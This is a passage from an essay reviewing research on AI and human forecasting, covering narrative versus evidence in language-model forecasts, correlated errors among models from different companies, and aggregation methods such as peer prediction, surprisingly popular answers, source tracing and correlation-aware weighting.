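Counting copies as separate evidence would make this much worse. Suppose an event has a 15% chance of happening, and an article about it is 1.5 times as likely to appear if it will happen as if it won't. One article should raise the probability to 21%. If three other outlets reprint it, the probability should stay at 21%. A forecaster who treats all four articles as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 four times and arrive at 47%. Lu and Zhang's results don't show that the models reasoned this way, but the averages are what one would expect if they did.

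Lu and Zhang found that misleading news coverage often leads language models to accept false conclusions. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, even after a majority vote.

### Tone against earnings

In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) gave six language models something close to the working test. Each model read invented company announcements and predicted whether the company's share price would react positively or negatively on the next trading day.

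The announcements varied in three ways, in every combination. The share price had risen or fallen by 3% to 12% over the previous 20 days, a trend traders call momentum. A short comment was cheerful ("I feel optimistic about this announcement") or gloomy, and the prompt stated that it contained no additional facts. The company's earnings had beaten or missed analysts' consensus forecast, by a small or a large margin. Khaybullina kept the actual earnings the same and changed the consensus, so a model could distinguish good results from bad ones only by comparing the two figures.

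Each effect in the table is the percentage-point change in the model's probability of a positive reaction when one input switched from bad to good. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model was asked only whether the earnings had beaten or missed the consensus.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Momentum | Tone | Earnings surprise | Correctly said "beat" or "miss" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
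| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55% |
| TinyLlama (1.1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 16.6 | 30.4 | −0.2 | 64% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7) | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8) | 20.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (7.6) | 10.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 96% |

Tone and momentum each moved the forecasts more than earnings did in five of the six models. For the four smallest, this may be weak evidence about the effect of stories, because they could barely tell whether earnings had beaten the consensus and so could hardly have used that information. TinyLlama's answers hardly depended on the announcement. Khaybullina asked each question twice, swapping which letter meant "positive", and the swap reversed TinyLlama's verdict in 83% of cases.

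Phi-3.5-mini is the most worrying case. It recognized whether earnings had beaten or missed expectations 84% of the time, yet a cheerful comment it had been told was empty moved its forecast almost seven times as much as the earnings did. When Khaybullina removed the comments, the earnings still moved the forecast by only about 6 points, so the comments weren't the reason the model made so little use of the earnings. By the working test, narrative mainly drove its forecasts. Momentum is harder to classify because past price movements can contain real information about future ones.

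The largest model did the reverse. Good earnings raised its forecast by 87 points, while a cheerful but empty comment still raised it by about 10. Responding to evidence doesn't necessarily make it a good forecaster. Share prices quite often fall after a company beats expectations, so an 87-point swing is probably too large. The announcements were invented, so the forecasts couldn't be checked against real price movements.

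Khaybullina ran compressed copies of the models. For one prompt, two copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressed differently, gave probabilities 46 points apart, so the exact figures apply only to the copies tested. The contrast between the largest model and the others is too big for differences in compression alone to explain, and it held whichever letters the models had to answer with.

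All the models in these three experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models of 2026 are far more capable. That could matter, because in Khaybullina's study the two smaller Qwen models ignored the earnings surprise, while the largest relied on it heavily. The three also differ in their training, so this doesn't show that a bigger model would always weigh evidence better. But a model that follows tone or counts articles may be a poor guide to what another will do, even within the same family.

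## Do AI forecasters make independent errors?

The small models in those experiments were weak forecasters, but the best AI systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as expert human forecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported on a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. The professionals' team won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported a similar tie between AI models and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

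Some of that second tie may come from copying. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it. An AI system can therefore do well on these questions by repeating a human crowd's forecast.

A group of accurate bots forecasts much better than one bot only if their errors differ. At Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the top ten did. If the weaker bots' errors had been unrelated, many of those errors would have canceled out in such a large team. The bots probably tended to make similar errors, although averaging many probabilities can also pull a forecast too far towards 50%.

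### Three companies, one set of errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how correlated the errors of models from different companies are. He gave 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, all resolved between 2019 and 2025, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model read the question and some background, but no news, and gave a single probability. These 2024-generation models are well behind today's best.

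Spiro defined the error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro reports 1.3. All three overstated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

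Some outcomes may have appeared in the models' training text. Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty, and the mean correlation on the rest was 0.78. He compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but that range comes from a 2014 study of human judgment, not from the same Metaculus questions, and the correlation depends heavily on which questions the forecasters answer.

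Suppose two perfect forecasters who have never met each give a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither made a mistake. Questions that nobody could have answered with confidence raise the correlation in the same way.

The Metaculus crowd's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from bad luck of this kind. The crowd's Brier score on the 568 questions was 0.084, and the models' errors had a variance of about 0.16 after allowing for their tendency to say yes. If the crowd foresaw everything that anyone could have, then about half of that variance was unforeseeable and identical for all three models. That half alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5. To reach 0.77, the other half of the models' errors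 must also correlate at about 0.5.

Leaving luck aside, the three models count as about 1.5 forecasters instead of 1.2. The true figure may be lower, because the crowd surely missed something that someone could have foreseen. But the crowd was reading the news and the models weren't, so part of their remaining shared error comes from missing the same information.

Models also share errors on questions that involve no luck. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that have a definite value. Averaging the answers of 30 agents typically reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 57%. The agents' answers to each question varied at random around a typical answer that was itself wrong. When different models each answered once,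 their errors had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 across four sets of questions.

### Did the human crowd follow the models?

If people consult chatbots before they forecast, the models' shared errors could spread to them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. He compared the crowd's last forecast before November 1 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The crowd had tended to move towards the forecasts that his three models later gave (a correlation of 0.20), but the crowd and the models might both have been approaching the truth. He therefore fitted the equation:

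change in the crowd's forecast = a + b₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast) + noise

The estimate of the models' pull on the crowd, b₂, was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models were 20 points above the crowd, the best estimate is that they drew it up by half a point, or 1.5 points at the upper end of the interval. The data therefore rule out a strong pull. A weak one remains possible, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but his figures imply about 1,300.

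The three models also didn't exist in early 2023. If the chatbot that people could consult at the time gave different answers, the test would have missed some of its influence.

Spiro's third study compares average errors by topic. The table shows by how many percentage points forecasts overstated the chance of a yes, with the crowd's questions split by whether they resolved before or after the launch.

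| Topic | Three models | Crowd, before | Crowd, after | Questions before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 20 / 11 |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 | 90 / 19 |
| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 | 34 / 6 |
| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 31 / 15 |
| Technology | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 | 16 / 8 |

The correlation between the models' column and the crowd's was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 after it. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' errors, the correlation should have risen. Spiro concludes that the models had learned people's existing errors from human-written text.

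That is plausible, but the comparison rests on five topics. Without technology, which has 16 questions, the earlier correlation drops to about 0.55. The later fall could easily be due to chance, since it depends partly on six health questions and eight technology questions. Both columns are also calculated from the same outcomes. If unusually few of the 16 technology events happened, the crowd and the models would both look too optimistic, even if they had made their forecasts in completely different ways.

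### Which newer models add anything

Newer models still resemble one another, some more than others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from the Metaculus AI Benchmark that resolved between May and July 2025. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained further on forecasting questions. The researchers gathered the evidence on each question beforehand and put it in a fixed prompt.

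They then tried all 101 mixtures of five forecasts with at most three from any one model, to find which would have scored best. The best mixture had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Next they removed each model in turn and found the best mixture without it. Removing Grok 4 worsened the score by about 1.7 points, and removing the specially trained model worsened it by about 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it was valuable in the mixture because its forecasts differed more from the others'.

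The team gained little from including Grok 4. On this scale, 50% earns 0 points and a certain, correct forecast earns 100. A forecaster who gives 81% instead of 80% to something that then happens gains about 1.8 points, slightly more than the team gained from Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best mixture using the same 113 questions they scored it on, which inflates its score, and they give no confidence intervals. They measured diversity by how much the models' forecasts differed, not how much their errors did, and a model can differ from the others simply by being wrong.

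Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold and told them not to search the internet. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

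He then fitted weights for the 15 models on 160 earlier questions, and the weighted combination scored 0.241 on the 94 later ones. Models whose errors were least like the others' tended to get the largest weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accuracy had almost no correlation with weight (−0.08). With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Since 0.241 is barely better than the score from always forecasting 50%, much of the gain may have come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%.

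Outcomes that leak into training data are a problem for all such comparisons. Many of the 208 questions in Douven's first set had resolved before some models' training ended. On that set, the average of the small open models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than the average of the large commercial models. On the 94 questions without this leakage, it was only 9% higher.

Choosing models for their differences can also make the consensus less accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, a task where, as in forecasting, models can make the same mistakes. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok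 4.5. The small models' mistakes differed from those of the leading models partly because the small models were wrong so often.

### Three models that nearly always say "Buy"

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded live daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. Of these cases, 97.0% were unanimous Buys when the market had risen over the previous month, and 95.6% were when it had fallen.

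The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from three independent voters with the same average accuracy.

The 0.96 mostly reflects the fact that all three models nearly always called Buy, since models that make the same call are right or wrong together when only two calls are possible. The comparison also covers only occasions when all three models called Buy or Sell, because Zhang doesn't count a Hold as a call. This leaves out cases in which one model called Sell and another called Hold. Over the whole period, 27.5% of DeepSeek's 746 calls were Sells, but it hardly ever called Sell when the other two also made a call.

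A consensus that stays at 96% Buys after the market falls looks narrative-driven by the working test, but a fall isn't necessarily a reason to sell. In this period, stocks rose over the following month 62% of the time after a fall, compared with 53% otherwise, so the models were right to keep buying. Two of them did respond to the fall when all their calls are counted. DeepSeek's share of Buys dropped from 82% to 68% and Gemini's from 97% to 88%, while Claude's went from 100% to 98%.

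### Thousands of economists with one forecast

Asking one model to play many experts doesn't produce many opinions. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o short biographies of 2,368 invented economic experts and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, from 2013 to 2025, as each expert. Every prompt also included the bank's latest press release and current economic data.

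The invented experts barely disagreed. The interquartile range of their forecasts was mostly under 0.001 percentage points, while the real panel's was at least about 0.17 points. Rounding exaggerates the contrast because the prompt asked for one decimal place, which makes the range exactly zero whenever the middle half of the answers round to the same figure. The standard deviation of the invented experts' forecasts was roughly a tenth of the real panel's.

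The real and invented panels were about equally accurate. In 7 of 16 comparisons for 2013 to 2023, their median forecasts had identical average errors. GPT-4o may have remembered some outcomes from those years, but it also did reasonably well in the six rounds after its training data ended. The near-unanimous panel was no more accurate than the one that disagreed, so its tiny spread was not a sign of accuracy. Leaving out the biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy.

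The experiment does not show what would happen if the experts believed different stories, because Iadisernia and Camassa kept only neutral biographies. They screened out people with a stated view, such as a skeptic who thought central banks held back growth by manipulating markets. The remaining experts had different jobs and research interests, but the prompts gave them no reason to disagree about how the economy works, and they all read the same press release.

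### Starting from the analysts' number

Models can also agree with professionals because their prompts tell them to. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, read companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. Both versions of the prompt included the stock analysts' consensus. One asked the model for its own figure. The other allowed it only to adjust the analysts' average, by up to 3 in either direction, and told it to keep the adjustment near zero unless the report contained strong evidence. This second version resembles the herding model in which a forecaster puts extra weight on matching the others, except that the weight comes from the instructions.

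Starting from the consensus raised the share of forecasts that fell within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%. It also raised the average error by 10.8.

That increase is suspiciously large. A forecast in the second version can't be more than 3 away from the analysts' average, so if the errors are in the same units, the analysts must have missed by at least 7.8 on average. Few companies earn that much per share in a quarter. A few extreme cases, or errors in the data, probably account for most of the increase.

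Comparisons with individual analysts, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, show less harm from starting with the consensus. Models that did so beat the median analyst about as often as before but beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often. They seem to have made fewer excellent forecasts without clearly improving their typical one.

The models' positions among the analysts also varied more when they started from the consensus. Each model's average position was between the 37th and 49th percentiles when it gave its own figures, but the averages ranged from the 30th to the 75th when the models started from the consensus. Some models consistently adjusted upwards and others downwards, so they could be close to the analysts and still disagree about whether the analysts were too high or too low.

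### Why models err together, and when it is a story

The simplest explanation for correlated errors is shared evidence. *Prompting for Policy* gave every expert the same press release, and Spiro's three models all read the same background and lacked the same news. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which each document contains its own independent error and each agent averages the documents it reads. Agents who read the same documents make identical errors, and the correlation falls as they share fewer documents. This kind of agreement is evidence-driven but adds little information, as with the forecasters who shared a public figure.

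But evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the study of judges, small open models and leading commercial ones read the same pairs of answers, yet the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. Among the leading models it was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini, so switching to another company's model did almost nothing to make errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for the small models, the correlation among the leading ones hardly changed. Something the leading models share must therefore matter too, although the adjustment would miss any pairs that are easy for small models but confusing for large ones. Leading models may also agree where the answer key is wrong, which would count as a shared error.

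Companies train their models in similar ways. One common step rewards a model for giving answers that people or other models prefer, which could teach different models the same habits. When Hossain and colleagues applied this kind of training to three small models, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because commercial training is far more extensive. If similar training did make models say yes too often, they would share a bias but not a story, as the pollsters did with their turnout assumption.

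Common training text is the explanation for correlated errors among AI forecasters that is most likely to involve a shared story. The companies train their models on much of the same public writing, which contains both facts and popular explanations of them. Suppose several models were trained on thousands of articles claiming that fast disinflation always costs jobs. If they apply that rule to any new set of figures, their agreement is narrative-driven, and their forecasts together count as one application of one method. If they have only learned the same facts about past recessions, they share evidence instead.

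Aitchison and colleagues gave five models the same evidence in the prompt, so the differences between them came from the models themselves. This is consistent with training causing the differences. The researchers suggest that Grok 4 may differ from the other four because its original training was different, but they didn't test this. Even a test that confirmed it wouldn't show whether the training text or the training methods mattered.

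Error correlations alone can't separate a learned story from learned facts, so the working test is needed here too. Iadisernia and Camassa's survey could be adapted for this by giving half of the invented experts one account of inflation and the other half the opposite account, while keeping the economic data the same. If the two halves gave different forecasts, the accounts would be influencing them. If all the forecasts stayed the same, the story in the prompt would not be affecting them, but the model could still be relying on one it had learned in training.

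## How can forecasts be collected so that agreement means more?

Most tests of a consensus use forecasts that someone else has already collected. The person running a panel can learn more, because they decide what the forecasters see, when they see it, and what they write down besides a number.

### Record the forecasts before anyone talks

The easiest method is to collect forecasts privately, show forecasters one another's answers, and then privately collect a second forecast from each of them. In Da and Huang's study of Estimize, the average of forecasts made without seeing others' forecasts was more accurate than the average of those made with them visible. Comparing the two rounds also shows how sharing changed the forecasts.

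Suppose four economists put the chance of a recession at 30, 40, 60 and 70%. They see each other's numbers and revise to 45, 48, 52 and 55%. The average is still 50%, so they have moved closer together without gaining any new information as a group. Suppose instead that one of them explains that the jobs figures are about to be revised, and all four move to around 35%. They may have learned something only one of them knew, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could have the same effect. A reader who sees only the revised forecasts would find close agreement in both cases.

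*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) used this design with small language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model answered alone, discussed the question in a group of three until the group agreed, and then gave a new private answer. In one task, the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph. Single models were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.0 before the discussion and 2.5 after it. The average of a group's three separate estimates was wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the number the group agreed on by about 2.5, so discussion reduced error more than averaging did. Models that saw the others' numbers without talking improved less. Groups made up of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

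Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite some studies of people in which social influence led to herding, and others in which small groups that talked did better than large crowds that didn't.

As on Estimize, recording forecasts first exposes only copying within the panel, not a story that everyone already believed.

### Ask what the others will say

When forecasters share public information, a plain average gives that information too much weight. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, correct for this by asking each forecaster for her own forecast and her prediction of the others' average.

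Suppose the true value of some quantity is 70, but public information points to 50. Each forecaster also has a private signal. These signals differ but average 70, and every forecaster weights public and private information equally.

1. A forecaster with a private signal of t reports ½ × 50 + ½ × t. Over a large panel, the forecasts average ½ × 50 + ½ × 70 = 60.
2. To predict the others' average, she assumes that they also give half their weight to the public 50. She can't see their private signals, but she expects them to average the truth, and her best estimate of the truth is her own forecast. Her prediction is therefore ½ × 50 + ½ × her forecast. Over the panel, these predictions average ½ × 50 + ½ × 60 = 55.
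3. The gap between 60 and 55 shows that the forecasters know something they don't expect the others to know, and that it points upwards.

To find out how far upwards, let s be the public information, θ the truth, w the weight on private information, F the mean forecast and G the mean prediction of the others. Then:

F = (1 − w)s + wθ

G = (1 − w)s + wF

Subtracting the second from the first gives F − G = w(θ − F), so θ = F + (F − G)/w. With w = 0.5, θ = 60 + 5/0.5 = 70, which is correct.

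An organizer rarely knows w, and guessing it is risky. In the example, a guess of 0.2 would give an estimate of 85. But w can't be more than 1, so the truth must lie at least F − G beyond the mean forecast. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" moves the forecast by that amount, to 2F − G. Here that gives 2 × 60 − 55 = 65, which halves the error.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes moving twice as far, to 3F − 2G. He shows that for a large panel that reasons as the model assumes, this is the biggest step that can never do worse on average than the plain mean. He compared both versions with the plain mean on data from twelve experiments, including these:

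| What people estimated | Error reduction from 2F − G | Error reduction from 3F − 2G |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin, each person having seen some private flips | 29% | 30% |
| Price of groceries in a photograph | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in a photographed meal | 5% | 9% |
| College basketball games, round of 16 | 2% | 3% |
| College basketball games, round of 64 | 1% | 1% |

The gains were largest for the coins, where the experimenters had handed out the private information, and smallest for the basketball games, the only future events in the set. Even with coins, people's answers drifted towards 50%, probably because they expected coins to be fair. Palley and Soll found that the correction helped less when a coin's true bias was close to 0% or 100%.

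A more serious problem for anyone worried about shared stories is that the minimal pivot corrects least when forecasters share the most. If the forecasters in the example gave their private signals a weight of only one tenth, F would be 52 and G would be 50.2. The pivot would then give 53.8, removing a tenth of the error. If they all relied entirely on the same story, each would predict the others perfectly, F would equal G, and the correction would be zero.

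### Look for the surprisingly popular answer

A similar method works for questions with a few possible answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to vote and also to predict how others will vote. Their method then selects the answer that got more votes than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People who know those rates but aren't sure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. The actual share is 60%, so "no" is surprisingly popular, meaning more people choose it than predicted, and it is correct.

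McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, explain that an answer should count for less if people would give it whether or not it was true. Goldman uses the same reasoning about followers who agree with a leader whether or not the leader is right.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Most people guess that an unfamiliar painting is cheap, so a majority of professionals recognized a $100,000 work only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%, so a correct minority could prevail.

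The surprisingly popular method has done less for forecasts of future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried it on American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. On football, it was right 51.4% of the time for the whole group of students, worse than a majority vote (53.9%). Among the fifth who did best on a football quiz, it was right 60.2% of the time, against 59.0% for the majority. Among people who knew a lot about politics, it called 91 of 110 races correctly, against 87.5 for the majority (a tie counted as half). On basketball, with a panel made up largely of fans and gamblers, it got 6.5 more games right out of 465 than the majority vote. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three studies. The method beat the majority vote each time for knowledgeable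 panels, but the gains are too small to rule out luck.

The method also needs people who can predict the others' votes. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out in an MIT article that if people guess those votes at random on a question with two options, the method just gives the majority's answer.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, with language models, the method is no better than a majority vote. They inferred the models' predictions of one another from how their answers had matched on many questions, rather than asking for those predictions. They argue that models lack the strong shared biases that the method corrects in people. That may be true for the multiple-choice questions they had in mind, but Spiro's three models did share a bias, since they all overstated the chance of a yes.

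For the recession panels, the method would depend on doubters who knew they were in the minority. If 65% of economists forecast a recession but they had expected 85% to do so, "no recession" would be the surprisingly popular answer. If nobody doubted the story, the method would not help.

### Trace the sources

An organizer can also ask each forecaster to list the sources behind the forecast, then trace each source to its origin and count the origins. Suppose five forecasters cite 14 documents between them. If nine trace back to the same official jobs report, three to one bank's research note and two to one survey of companies, the 14 documents have only three original sources.

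Even three is generous, because the forecasters rely so heavily on one of them. If the average forecast gives each origin a weight equal to its share of the documents, and the origins have independent errors of similar size, the effective number of sources is:

1 / [(9/14)² + (3/14)² + (2/14)²] ≈ 2.1

Giving the three origins equal weight would raise this to 3.

A forecast is easier to trace to its evidence when software makes it. *LEAP* (2026) introduces a method in which a language model assesses what each item of evidence implies about the answer, one item at a time, and a fixed formula combines these assessments with a starting estimate. Anyone can see how much each item contributed, delete one and recalculate. A formula like this will still count a reprinted article twice unless somebody removes the copy first.

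The main weakness of tracing forecasts to their sources is that forecasters may cite sources they didn't rely on. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that an AI system can produce coherent reasoning and a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. An organizer can test whether a forecast relied on a cited source by withdrawing the source and seeing whether the forecast changes. Tracing also misses shared assumptions about how to interpret evidence. For example, two economists may cite entirely different data but interpret both sets using the same belief about disinflation.

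### Give the forecasters different evidence

An organizer can decide beforehand what the forecasters will have in common, instead of finding out afterwards. If each forecaster gets different documents, their first answers are separate readings of separate evidence. They can then pool their evidence.

People are not good at pooling information. In "hidden profile" experiments, which began in the 1980s, each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), these groups spend much more time on facts that everyone already knows than on facts that only some members hold, and they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have the full information. Groups of language models often fail in the same way.

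In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested pooling on forecasts by giving 202 resolved Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, or three copies of one of them. For each question, they prepared three pieces of background from Metaculus comments. In some groups every model got all three pieces, and in others each model got a different one. The models forecast alone, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again.

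The scores are log losses, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Before sharing | After sharing | Chance of a gap this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 18% |
| Different models, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 1.7% |
| Same model, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 72% |
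| Same model, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 14% |

Sharing improved the log loss of different models by about 0.02, from 0.501 to 0.481, but didn't help copies of the same model. The gain is small, equivalent to always giving the eventual outcome a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6%. Schneider and Schramm also ran four comparisons without adjusting for that, and with an adjustment the p-value of 1.7% would narrowly miss the usual threshold.

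Dividing the background information among the models made hardly any difference, but the experiment was a poor test. Who has the information can't matter much if it is of little use, and it didn't significantly improve the models' first forecasts even when they received all of it.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* describes InfoDelphi, a system that forecasts better when evidence is divided among its agents. Every agent gets the most relevant half of the documents on a question, and the system divides the rest among them. The agents then exchange arguments and the documents they cite but never see one another's probabilities, so they can't simply move towards the group's number. On 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the system's Brier score was 13.2% better than that of the strongest rival method, and on 231 questions from another set it was 17.6% better. The second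 result is the fairer test, because the researchers had tuned a final adjustment on the Polymarket questions.

The agents in InfoDelphi were all copies of one model, and most of the gain from discussion disappeared when the researchers gave them identical evidence. Copies of a model can therefore gain from discussion if they have read different, useful documents. Accuracy was about the same whether the agents had 30, 50 or 70% of the documents in common, probably because they passed on what was in their private documents during the discussion.

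An agent with useful private evidence also has to speak up. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes tests in which every agent read a briefing that favored the weaker of two candidates, while some agents held private clues pointing to the better one. Agents could see their neighbors' public answers but not their private ones. Groups gained less from discussion when agents kept their disagreement to themselves. An organizer can detect this hidden disagreement by collecting a private answer alongside the public one.

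Giving forecasters different evidence can also expose a shared story, if the organizer checks the answers they give before conferring. Suppose half of a panel reads only the weak housing figures and the other half only the strong hiring figures. If both halves at first put the chance of recession at 65%, their agreement can't have come from what they read.

### Weight the forecasters by skill and overlap

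If the panel has a track record, the organizer can replace the plain average with one that gives more weight to accurate forecasters and less to those whose errors repeat another forecaster's. These weights depend on shared errors, which the Bernhardt test cancels out.

For two forecasters whose errors average zero, have typical sizes a and b and have a correlation of r, the best weight on the first is:

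(b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

Suppose one forecaster is typically off by 1 point and another by 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The most accurate weighted average gives the first forecast 92% of the weight and the second 8%. The second forecaster is only slightly less accurate, but most of what she knows is already in the first one's forecast.

These weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. With 20 past forecasts, an estimate of a correlation that is really 0.8 will fall between about 0.69 and 0.87 two-thirds of the time. At 0.69, the first forecaster's weight is 78%. At 0.87, it is 113%, and the second forecaster's is *minus* 13%. The organizer would then be subtracting a decent forecast because of noise in a short record, even if the size of each forecaster's errors were already known. A panel of 38 has 703 correlations to estimate, but a quarterly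 survey takes ten years to produce 40 results, and panelists join and leave during that time.

This is why the plain average is hard to beat in practice. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* describes a compromise that keeps the differences in skill but uses a single correlation for every pair of forecasters. This method did better than the alternatives on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short histories.

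AI forecasters have much longer records, since a model can answer thousands of questions in a day. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used ForecastBench to compare 70 model forecasters in 16 groups. The models in each group had more than 1,000 questions in common. The researchers learned the weights for combining forecasts on one set of questions and tested them on another. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so the best pair's result was probably partly luck. Adding more than two models didn't consistently help.

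Estimating models' skill from how often they agree could be the wrong approach for spotting a shared story, because models that repeat the same mistake agree with one another and would look skilled. Ai and colleagues estimate skill this way, which lets them weight models without waiting for outcomes. They show that for yes-or-no questions, a model that is right with probability x should get a weight proportional to the logarithm of x/(1 − x), if the models err independently. A model that is right 90% of the time then counts about as much as five that are right 60% of the time. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) uses a safer method, in which each agent must produce its own number and gets weight only after its forecasts have been compared with those of a simple reference method.

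### Change the evidence, then change the telling

None of these methods shows directly whether a story is holding a consensus together. For that, the organizer has to run the working test.

This is easy with a language model, because the same model can answer every version of a question hundreds of times with no memory of the others. Xu and colleagues note that models can be sensitive to tiny changes in their input, so the organizer also needs a control. If rewording the same story moves the forecast by 4 points, a 5-point move from a different story is weak evidence that the change of story mattered.

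Changing the evidence is more revealing when the model may have learned the story in training. An organizer who suspects that a model applies the rule "disinflation always ends in recession" can give it data from invented economies in which inflation is falling fast while hiring, spending and lending all improve. If the model's odds of recession barely change as those figures improve, its forecast probably depends mostly on the rule.

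Running this test on people takes many forecasters. A forecaster who has read one version can't forget it, as Musolff and colleagues' false stories showed, so each person can see only one version, and the organizer has to compare randomly chosen groups. Suppose economists' recession odds typically differ from their average by 20 points. Detecting a 5-point effect of the story four times in five would take about 250 economists in each group. A panel of 38, split in two, could detect only an effect of about 18 points with the same reliability.

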